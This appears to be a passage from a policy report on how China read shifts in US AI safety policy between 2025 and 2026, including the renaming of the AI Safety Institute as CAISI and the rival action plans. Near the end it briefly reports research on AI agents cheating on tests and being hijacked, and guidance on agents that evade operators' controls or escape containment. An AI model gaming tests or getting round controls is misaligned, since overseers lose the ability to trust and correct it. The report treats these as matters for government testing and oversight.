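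Global Times, which had accused Washington of hypocrisy over the Geneva talks the year before, ran a short report, *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025), that consisted mostly of Guo's reply. It quoted one outside commentator, Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that hegemony "continues to be the primary barrier to the advancement of AI" and was disrupting joint efforts. In his account, the Americans had refused to sign because they wanted to dominate, and "continues" implies that he did not think the attitude was new.

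The official English-language press treated the refusal mainly as an opportunity. *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025), in China Daily, opened by citing "analysts" for the claim that America's absence from the pledge gave Xi's Initiative "greater relevance". It quoted two analysts, neither of them on the American refusal. One, the head of an institute in Pakistan, praised the opportunities China offered developing countries. The other, Andy Mok of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, said DeepSeek's success had exposed the weakness of the idea that only the American model could produce progress. Cao faulted the United States for an "America first" approach that would not open its technology to everyone. The Initiative does call for cooperation to prevent risks, but Cao mostly presented it as a way of sharing the benefits of AI.

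Gong (2025) made much the same case in *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*, published in Science and Technology Daily on 1 March. Gong saw the American and British refusals as a warning that the international community would fragment further if countries pursued their own AI agendas, and Vance's speech as proof that the United States meant to strengthen its dominance. Gong also described Europe as a competitor, citing von der Leyen's speech and Macron's wish to keep up with the United States and China. The article presented China as the power that wants AI to benefit humanity, with the Initiative and the UN resolution as evidence.

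On 11 February, before Vance spoke, China Daily (2025) was already describing Zhang's presence as a sign of China's readiness to work with others on a technology that had no unified international governance. The refusal gave the newspaper a convenient contrast for a message it was publishing anyway, so these articles should not be read as a reassessment prompted by the refusal. The writers would have had the same reason to promote the Initiative whether or not they thought American officials feared AI.

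### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu Ying, who held no government post, spoke more fully about AI risk than any other Chinese participant. She is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to London, and leads the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. On 10 February she joined a panel on the science of AI safety at a Tony Blair Institute side event. The other panellists were Bengio and Alondra Nelson, who had advised Biden on AI policy.

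Fu jokingly thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" International AI Safety Report, said that the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages, and admitted that she had not finished it, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the record from her own centre, Tsinghua CISS, leaves out the jokes. In it, she says the report received much attention in China and describes Chinese scientists as "broadly aligned" with foreign colleagues on safety.

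She divided Chinese concern about AI into three levels. The first was how companies and public bodies were already using AI in finance, city management and health care, which called for regulation and technical fixes. The second was the risks of further development, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could match people across most kinds of mental work. The third was "geopolitical interference". The United States led in frontier research and China in applying AI across a large manufacturing economy, and she thought combining the two would be the best route to safe use, though few people expected that to happen.

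Fu said that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. Her wording is stronger in the Chinese text, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), which refers to an American technology "blockade and suppression" directed at China. She connected this to the risk of losing control of AI by recalling a 2019 meeting in Beijing at which Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, had raised his fears about the technology. She had told him that people would find a way to control AI if the United States and China cooperated with everyone else, but that the machines were "more likely to gain the upper hand" if countries used advanced AI against one another. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a report for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, treated this warning and her doubts about cooperation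 as the main news of the panel.

Fu argued that rivalry between states made the danger worse, and that Washington was chiefly responsible for the rivalry. She could hold that view whether or not American officials feared AI, and in her story Kissinger raises the subject. She did criticise some AI developers on safety grounds, in a dispute with Bengio over open-source models, whose workings anyone can examine. Bengio feared that criminals would misuse such models. Fu replied that openness helped people find faults, and that the opacity of some large companies' models was more worrying. The Chinese version refers to large companies in "some countries", presumably American ones, but she was criticising the companies, not their government.

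Fu's article on the same themes, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), ran in the South China Morning Post on 12 February, the day after Vance's speech, and appeared on Tsinghua's site on 21 February. Most of it repeats her panel remarks, with small changes. The article refers to China's close attention to the risks of "generative AI", where the panel record has "AGI risks". "Generative AI" is a much milder phrase, but an editor may simply have misread the abbreviation. She added that the collision between fast technological progress and worsening relations "should never have happened", and recalled Xi telling Trump before Trump's inauguration that their countries had extensive common interests. She did not mention Vance, the refusal to sign or the revocation of Biden's order.

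The article's early date could explain this, because she may have finished writing before Vance spoke. But Fu made the same complaint when she met French journalists on 12 February, the day after the refusal. In China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025), she said that the United States insisted on strategic competition while China preferred cooperation with mutual respect, and that AI "should not be used to promote hegemony".

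State media reported only part of what she had said. Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025) led with her warning that AI could beat humankind if countries faced it separately, and included the accusation against the United States. It left out Bengio and his objection to open-source models, as well as her announcement that China now had its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

### Other scholars and the Chinese visitors

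Chinese specialists on the United States had low expectations before Trump took office. Sun Chenghao (2025), a fellow at Fu's centre, wrote in *Trump's Decision-Making Style and China Relations*, published on 3 January, that Trump's first term had established a strategy of competing with China and had severely squeezed the space for cooperation. He was writing about the whole relationship, not AI, but a scholar with that view would not have expected much from Trump on joint work against AI risk.

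On 19 February Sun wrote about the subject again in China Daily, with Wang Yexu, a graduate student. They recommended that China strengthen its economic ties with developing countries, assess the supply-chain risks that American technology policy created, and seek international help in improving the governance of science and technology.

The least formal evidence comes from Geopolitechs, a Chinese newsletter whose author went to several side events in Paris and reported what other Chinese visitors had said, some of it privately. According to the newsletter, Vance's attack on EU-style regulation shocked some of them. Many had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed on AI safety governance, and they now saw a rift. Some speculated that China might therefore work more closely with Europe, though most were sceptical because of deep ideological and policy differences.

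These visitors were surprised about the transatlantic alliance, and that surprise need not have changed their view of how much Washington feared a catastrophe. According to the newsletter, the Chinese delegation also thought Biden's government had used the network of AI safety institutes to set testing standards within the West, creating a de facto regulatory framework that shut China out. The author didn't know what Trump would do with the institutes but doubted the overall direction would change much.

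To observers who saw the network that way, it was at best ambiguous evidence of American concern, so they would have had little reason to regret its loss.

When discussing safety, the visitors mostly talked about the summit as a whole. Many felt that the emphasis had moved from safety to development and innovation, and that the EU was now joining the race. Some expected the debate over existential risk to cool until scientists could produce stronger evidence that the danger was close. The visitors did not single out the United States in these comments, and a European attendee could have reached the same conclusions.

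### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Xinhua's report on Fu omitted the announcement about the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its public debut at an official side event in Paris. The fullest history of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents.

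The launch of a Chinese institute as Washington was losing interest in safety was probably not mainly a bid to take over leadership from the United States, because Chinese interest in creating one began earlier. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and the idea of a national institute took hold after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced theirs. In June 2024 Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the suggestion. The next month the Party leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise and regulate AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Several groups then seem to have competed for the role of national institute, setting up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and even websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

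In September 2024, before the American election, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations naming the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly analogous to a safety institute. The Chinese name has kept the same word for "network" since. The government may have given its final approval after Trump's victory, and his return may have affected the timing. But the plan was a response to what London and Washington had done in 2023, when they were taking safety more seriously.

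Its founders presented the body differently to different audiences. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be deliberate, to emphasise safety abroad and development at home. The website was only in English. Fu told the Paris panel that the network was equivalent to other countries' institutes, and that China had chosen a network so that everyone could take part.

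In practice, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes resembled them very little. It linked existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed phone number and address were at Tsinghua. By June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year. It did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes. Geopolitechs called it a loose network with no secretariat and questionable significance, and suspected that it reflected a lack of unified leadership among Chinese institutions.

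Still, the document its founders presented at the launch went much further on catastrophic risk than the statement China signed the same week. It proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans", a scientific consensus on red lines, and the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. It also proposed the United Nations as the central forum, with an active role for the safety institutes, which Singer and colleagues consider notable because Beijing usually prefers to work through the UN.

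The experts behind CnAISDA seem to have been sincerely concerned about AI's dangers. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would certainly be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. The government probably backed CnAISDA for a different reason. Singer and colleagues think it mainly wanted to take part in international discussions, because the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth through AI. If so, the government had reason to launch CnAISDA whatever it believed about American intentions, as long as there were still international discussions to join.

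### How much confidence there was to lose

Public statements by Chinese experts vary in how much they reveal about what the experts believe. Logogram argues that it is implausible that Chinese scientists warn of AI risk to fool foreigners, because most of them do so in Chinese, at events in China, with no publicity in English. The essay allows that some may speak up mainly to join a supposed global class of farsighted technical thinkers, and argues that this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Yao's warning is credible by these standards, since he gave it in Shanghai and has worked on the subject with foreign scientists for years. Fu also has a long record, having led work on a set of principles for safe and controllable AI in 2019.

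Neither test shows much about what Fu privately thought of Washington, because a retired diplomat would criticise American technology restrictions in front of foreigners whatever she believed. The same applies even more to Guo and the state newspapers. The conversations that Geopolitechs reported are better evidence because they include surprise and scepticism that no official line required, but a single author reported them and did not name the speakers.

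Chinese observers may have lowered their estimate of US concern about AI safety, as many Europeans did. Or they may have already had little confidence in that concern, and seen the US retreat as confirming what they thought or as an opportunity for China.

The evidence better supports the view that Chinese commentators already had a low estimate of Washington's willingness to cooperate than the view that they lowered it. The main evidence that they lowered it is the shock at Vance's speech, which concerned Europe. Fu's complaint on 10 February was in effect a judgement that Washington would not sacrifice its technological lead for cooperation. She made it before Vance spoke and based it on "past years", most of them under Biden. Sun had expected little before the inauguration. The Global Times column on the Geneva talks had made a similar argument in May 2024, when American policy on AI safety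 was at its most active.

The Chinese reaction is poor evidence of whether American concern about AI safety fell in early 2025. Observers who already believed that Washington would put its lead in AI first had little reason to react when a new president said so openly. Their silence about the revoked order shows only that their dispute with the Americans was not about safety. They may still have thought the order mattered for safety.

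If anyone in China lost hope in Washington that winter, it was probably the people who built CnAISDA. They had watched the American institute closely enough to want a counterpart, and a body designed to work with other institutes loses much of its purpose if the most important one closes or will not engage. Singer and colleagues later listed uncertainty about the American institute, and the new administration's preference for opportunity over safety, among the obstacles to CnAISDA's work with the United States. But Fu, CnAISDA's most prominent advocate in Paris, expressed no disappointment in public.

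## The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June 2025

The scientists behind CnAISDA wanted foreign counterparts to work with, but in early 2025 nobody abroad could be sure that the American institute, US AISI, would survive. Between February and May it lost its director, missed the Paris summit and nearly lost most of its staff. On 3 June the Commerce Department decided to keep the institute, but took "safety" out of its name and rewrote its instructions.

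### Four months of doubt

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. She wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was "bright", but according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), nobody knew what the administration planned to do with it. The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left at the start of the year.

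Two days later, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said the administration had cancelled trips to Paris by officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, including the institute's staff. Two advisers from the White House science office would go with Vance. Less than three months earlier, foreign testing bodies had joined a network chaired by the United States.

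On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, as part of a drive led by Elon Musk's "efficiency" team. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, explained for Fortune that this could end the institute because the cuts were aimed at employees still on probation, usually those in their first year, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were on probation. But the same rule threatened the NIST office that handed out subsidies for chip factories, so the plan was better evidence of how the administration meant to shrink the government than of its view of AI.

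American advocates of AI regulation were still alarmed. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had sounded friendlier at his confirmation hearing, where he praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted light-touch standards, set "so the world heeds our standards".

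The institute narrowly avoided the worst of the cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, published on 29 May. The name the administration was then planning still contained the word "safety". One source who had seen an early draft of the press release said it gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

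### What the new mandate kept and added

Five days later Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it six tasks in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Set beside what US AISI had been doing, they look like this:

| Area | US AISI under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Taskforce on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber capabilities | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
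| Access to models | Non-binding agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Guidance | Guidelines on evaluating and reducing risks | Guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Social harms | Authenticating AI-generated content, reducing algorithmic discrimination | Not listed |
| Foreign AI | Keeping adversaries from misusing American technology | Testing adversaries' systems for capabilities, backdoors and covert influence; tracking international competition |
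| Work abroad | Chairing the international network of institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; securing American "dominance" of AI standards |

The testing of cyber, biological and chemical dangers carried over almost intact. Lutnick's list omits nuclear weapons, though "such as" leaves room for them. It also omits loss of control, which Biden's order had included. The word "demonstrable" fits that risk badly, because in mid-2025 it was still mostly a prediction. Observers who worried chiefly about losing control of AI systems therefore had reason to find the new mandate inadequate, even if those who worried chiefly about engineered diseases could have found it adequate.

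The biggest reversal was in the work abroad. The old institute's strategy, which the Commerce Department published in May 2024, started from the principle that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and Raimondo spoke of writing rules together with partners. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) noted that the old institute had also talked to allies about a level playing field for companies, so the commercial motive was not entirely new. But CAISI now had instructions to protect American companies from other governments' rules, which included the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was responsible for enforcing the act on general-purpose models, and it also belonged to the network of institutes, which Lutnick did not mention.

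Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd criticism of US AISI, which had no regulatory power and tested models only with the companies' consent. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick had promised in the same statement to hold AI to national security standards.

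### Two ways to read a name

Foreign officials could easily read the new name as an admission that the US was retreating from AI safety. The administration had already revoked the order on AI risk and mocked safety in Paris, and now it had removed the word "safety" from the name of the one federal body responsible for testing for AI dangers. Nextgov took the change as further evidence that the administration put innovation first, and Carvao saw the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation".

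Others thought the same work would continue under a name that Republicans could defend. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Brad Carson, the president of ARI, who called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson was not an apologist for the administration, and had warned in February that cuts at NIST would be "a gift to China". But he was also asking Congress to give the centre more resources and authority, and a body that Republicans saw as their own would be easier to fund. MacKenzie made the same appeal to Republicans by adding that NIST's work in this area had begun during Trump's first term.

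The draft that Axios described slightly supports the second view. If officials were still considering a name with "safety" in it shortly before the announcement, at least some people in the administration must have found the word acceptable. Those who preferred it may also have lost an argument, in which case the final name is evidence of who won. Axios suggested a better test than the name, which was how much money the administration would put into NIST.

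If the government had lost interest in catastrophic risk, weapons-related testing would probably have dwindled, or at least survived only where it served some other purpose. If the renaming was mostly cosmetic, CAISI should have kept its testers, its access to models and some influence over decisions.

### What CAISI did next

CAISI kept testing models. In March 2026, NIST told its advisory committee that CAISI was assessing them for dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemistry and biology (NIST, 2026). CAISI still chaired TRAINS, the taskforce on national-security risks launched in November 2024, with members from the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its memoranda with frontier developers gave it access to models before and after release, and the companies waived their terms of service so that its staff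 could try to break the safeguards.

CAISI also did research relevant to loss of control, though the June mandate had not explicitly asked for it. Its researchers studied how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, cheat on standard tests to get higher scores. They also built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of invented files, and used it to measure how easily an attacker could hijack an agent working there.

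The five priorities that NIST listed for CAISI were rather different: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Nothing in that list indicates that the centre tested for biological weapons. Its best-publicised results were also about China. It published evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026, the first with "shortcomings and risks" in its title. An administration with no fear of catastrophe would gladly fund a search for flaws in a rival's product, so these reports are poor evidence of concern about catastrophe, whatever their technical merit.

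In June 2026 even those reports stopped. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd cited a Wall Street Journal report that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, partly because its work on DeepSeek had warned businesses off unsafe Chinese systems. The order came around the time Trump gave the National Security Agency a leading role in classified cyber testing. A government that had become more worried about cyberattacks might well keep its results secret, so the order does not show indifference, but it left outsiders, including foreign governments, with less information to judge by.

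CAISI continued to publish guidance on method. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That month it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. The practices include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before the agent resumes work, and telling the government. They address a practical form of loss of control, and by then a summer of reports about agents escaping their makers' control had made that risk demonstrable.

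Chemistry work continued too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the centre to measure how far models help with chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly; the best answered about two-thirds. The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is central to the fear that AI will help novices make weapons. On this evidence, the technical programme of 2024 continued through both changes of name.

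CAISI struggled to keep a director in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, because poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. A month later the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials said the White House had asked its staff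 to report there informally, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026). Some critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others hoped it would gain prominence and money.

CAISI was short of money. The Associated Press puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan. It says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thought $15 million too little for the tasks the administration had assigned to CAISI. The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that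 CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, which Transformer explains was the most a procedural ceiling allowed. An earlier draft of a broader bill had proposed $100 million.

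Transformer concluded in July that CAISI was not under threat but "has been sidelined". The centre was still testing frontier models and had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who led its safety work. But its evaluations seemed to have little influence when officials decided that summer whether particular models could go on sale. Transformer also noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Those documents may understate CAISI's findings, because it gave its results to companies in confidence.

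Carson was right about the testing, and the sceptics were right to doubt how much the government would let it matter. The sceptics' point is more relevant to estimating US concern about safety. Washington gives up very little by running a small programme that examines models with their makers' permission, and an administration could keep one going because it cared about safety, wanted intelligence about China, or knew that both parties in Congress liked it. The centre's survival is therefore only a weak signal of concern. Findings that regularly delayed American products would have been a stronger one.

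### The network loses "safety" too

In December 2025 the members of the international network of institutes met in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator. It did not mention the American chairmanship, but still listed the United States among the ten members, the same ten as in 2024.

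MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) led with the removal of "safety" from the network's name. The official explanation was that the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A year earlier, the network had announced in its mission statement a new phase of international cooperation "on AI safety". Now its members spoke of the science of measurement and evaluation, and of public trust.

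The British announcement gives no sign that the Americans insisted on removing "safety" from the network's name, though they may have. Britain had dropped the word from its own institute's name four months before the United States did. Once the two members with the most technical expertise no longer called themselves safety institutes, the network's old name fitted badly. A neutral name also made it easier for an American body with CAISI's instructions to stay. The Singaporean and Canadian institutes still had "safety" in their names in 2026.

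The network continued its work under the new name. Members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), completed their first joint guidance, which covers how independent evaluators can choose a test, make results comparable and get the best performance from a model. UK AISI describes the guidance as building on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", the guideline on automated evaluations that CAISI had released in draft a few months before. The partners therefore treated CAISI as a source of usable methods a year after Lutnick told it to guard against their regulations.

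Three other members published papers on the same themes. The Singaporean institute wrote about testing whole AI systems and not just the models inside them, and the French one about what to test first when time and money are short. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should share as much as they can, holding back only sensitive material such as data on weapons or ways of defeating safeguards. By contrast, the Americans had just stopped publishing results on individual models.

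This cooperation shows that the partners found the network worth keeping, but neither it nor their joining in 2024 shows what they thought of Washington. British ministers had good reason to avoid criticizing a body with privileged access to American models, and in December Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke only of trust and of Britain's new role. Britain also had a separate link to CAISI. The British institute is the only foreign government body that NIST named among CAISI's partners under a memorandum of understanding. According to Transformer, which has British roots, the British institute had been the better of the two at the work the memorandum covers.

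Researchers who had hoped to build on the institutes after Paris might have feared a worse outcome. The American institute had survived, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's plan for a narrow process on frontier security required. But the plan also required the US government to see such a process as in its interest, and the instruction to resist foreign regulation suggested that it did not.

Chinese institutions had less basis for cooperating with CAISI. They had never belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, CAISI's mandate treated Chinese models as those of an adversary, and CAISI's published evaluations compared DeepSeek unfavourably with American systems. The new mandate removed much of the uncertainty about the American institute that had hindered CnAISDA, but not in the way CnAISDA's founders would have wanted.

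After June 2026, the partners also had less information. They could still read CAISI's advice on how to test frontier models, but they could no longer see its test results unless the Americans shared them privately.

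## From the rival action plans to the New Delhi summit, July 2025 to February 2026

Seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the American institute, the White House published the strategy that Trump had ordered in January. America's AI Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan followed three days later at a conference in Shanghai. The Americans wrote about winning a race and the Chinese about solidarity, so a reader could easily conclude that China now cared more about the dangers of AI. On catastrophic risk, however, the American plan is the more specific of the two:

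| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Test frontier models for these dangers; enforce screening of synthetic DNA orders in federally funded research | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Test frontier models; create a centre for sharing information on threats | Not named, though data security is |
| Loss of control | Not named; research on interpretability and "AI control systems" | Not named; "controllability" is a general aim |
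| Who does the testing | CAISI, with developers and other agencies | No body named |
| Emergencies | Add AI to existing plans for responding to cyber incidents | Share information and develop emergency responses |
| Work abroad | Get allies to adopt DNA screening and export controls; oppose "burdensome" international rules | Use the UN as the main channel; recognise each other's safety assessments |

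### The safety passages in the American plan

The last two of the thirty headings on the White House's summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, are frontier model evaluation and biosecurity, after deregulation, free speech, data centres and exports. *The AI Action Plans*, an analysis on the American law and security policy site Just Security, notes that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan. Someone who read only the opening pages, or searched for that phrase, would have missed most of what the administration said about safety.

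In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025; full text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents), the White House warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and listed cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that CAISI test frontier models for these risks, together with their developers and agencies that had the right expertise. In June, Lutnick had directed CAISI to "demonstrable" risks. The plan went a little further by including risks that had not yet been demonstrated.

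The White House justified the tests partly by arguing that, because American companies led the field, the risks in their models likely indicated what foreign adversaries would soon possess. An administration would want such tests whether it feared a disaster caused by an American model or only wanted to know what China would be able to do next.

The biosecurity passage is stronger evidence of concern. Trump's officials kept Biden's screening condition for federally funded laboratories that buy synthetic DNA, and wanted to tighten it. They recommended that the government require screening of both sequences and customers, and enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They also proposed a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that a buyer refused by one company would find it harder to buy from another. Most of the document was about removing requirements,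 but here the administration was willing to impose them, though on laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

The US plan addressed loss of control only indirectly. The White House acknowledged that even the engineers who build frontier systems often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. Researchers who fear losing control of AI have long asked for such work, but the White House's stated reason was that an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake".

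Other passages of the plan cover preparing for failures. The White House wanted cyberattack response teams to plan for AI systems as well, and federal agencies and researchers to meet at least twice a year to compare testing methods. The plan's introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in its *Noteworthy* (2025), includes watching for unforeseen risks from AI among the government's tasks.

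None of this gave the government new power over frontier developers. The plan does not restore Biden's reporting duty, which it describes as part of an order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also lets developers decide whether to release a model's weights, and encourages them to do so. Once a company has published the weights, anyone can modify the model and strip out its safeguards. Yet if CAISI's testing found beforehand that the model could help someone make a weapon, nothing in the plan would let CAISI delay the release. Just Security's analysis noted that the White House had praised open models without discussing their risks, whereas Biden's officials had studied those risks at length before deciding that restrictions were premature.

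American specialists saw gaps too. The US-based Institute for Security and Technology called the plan a missed opportunity because it did not adequately address artificial general intelligence, which the institute thought could arrive in the near term. It said that ignoring this possibility endangered both America's strategic advantage and "effective control over such powerful systems".

### The Chinese plan and the Shanghai conference

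The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has thirteen points, most of them about development: infrastructure, industry, data, energy, open-source software, and help for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessment, management matched to the level of risk, a system for testing and evaluation, more interpretable models, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. The preamble refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges".

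China's Global AI Governance Action Plan does not specify the risks. It does not mention biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or AI systems escaping human control, and it sets no threshold at which a developer should stop. It also assigns the work to nobody in particular, as might be expected of a text addressed to every country. But the scientists who launched CnAISDA in Paris five months earlier were also writing for an international audience, and they proposed red lines and early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risk, neither of which the plan includes.

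The document's status is slightly uncertain. The Shanghai conference, rather than the Chinese government directly, issued it, so Just Security's analysis treated it more as a sign of where policy was heading than as an instruction. But the Foreign Ministry published the full text, and the premier, Li Qiang, opened the conference.

Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of CnAISDA, had predicted that the conference would be an early test of how seriously China's top leaders would engage. Li's speech was mixed evidence. As Geopolitechs summarised it, he asked countries to make AI accessible to all, innovate together, and govern the technology jointly so that it would ultimately benefit humanity. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC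 2025* (2025) lists another new body, a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which would focus on coordinating policy and helping countries with less expertise build capacity.

Participants discussed the dangers of AI more at events around the main programme than in it. The *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety group, describes the conference as a hub for workshops and policy meetings, and Concordia held its own forum on safety and governance there.

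### Had the two countries changed places?

The American magazine WIRED, reporting from Shanghai, described the United States and China as having switched positions. The two governments' public statements fit that description. Under Biden, American officials had talked about dangers while Chinese officials complained about chips. Now China's premier was calling for joint governance and the White House was promising to cut red tape.

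It also fits how other outlets presented the plans. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* found a "stark contrast" between American nationalism and a Chinese agenda built on cooperation, inclusion and respect for sovereignty. It warned that governance could split into rival blocs, with developing countries under growing pressure to choose one. Its security section covers the American complaints about Chinese influence and the tighter chip controls, but not the tests for dangerous capabilities or the DNA screening. This omission makes the contrast look much starker than it was.

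*Toward a Shared Future* (Biegon 2025), carried by the Kenyan state broadcaster KBC, called the adoption of the Chinese plan a significant milestone and emphasised openness, safety and fair access for the global South. The article is useful evidence of how Beijing's offer sounded in Nairobi, but much weaker evidence of how Kenyans judged Washington, since a country short of computing power has reason to welcome an offer of help whatever it thinks of American policy.

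The strongest evidence against the idea of a swap comes from the other Just Security article, which compared the plans on adoption, exports and risk and found the two governments converging on all three. It described both as treating safety as a legitimate concern that clearly mattered less than economic growth. Washington had downgraded safety, which had nearly equal status with opportunity under Biden, while Beijing had slowly increased its discussion of frontier risks over a few years. The article judged that the American approach to frontier risks remained the more sophisticated and detailed, because the United States had started with much more developed institutions.

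It also suggested that the two governments had converged because both seemed to believe they could manage the risks after gaining a competitive advantage, and neither wanted strong safety measures that the other might ignore. If that is right, low estimates of both US and Chinese concern would be reasonable. However, this explanation is an inference from the plans, since neither government had stated it.

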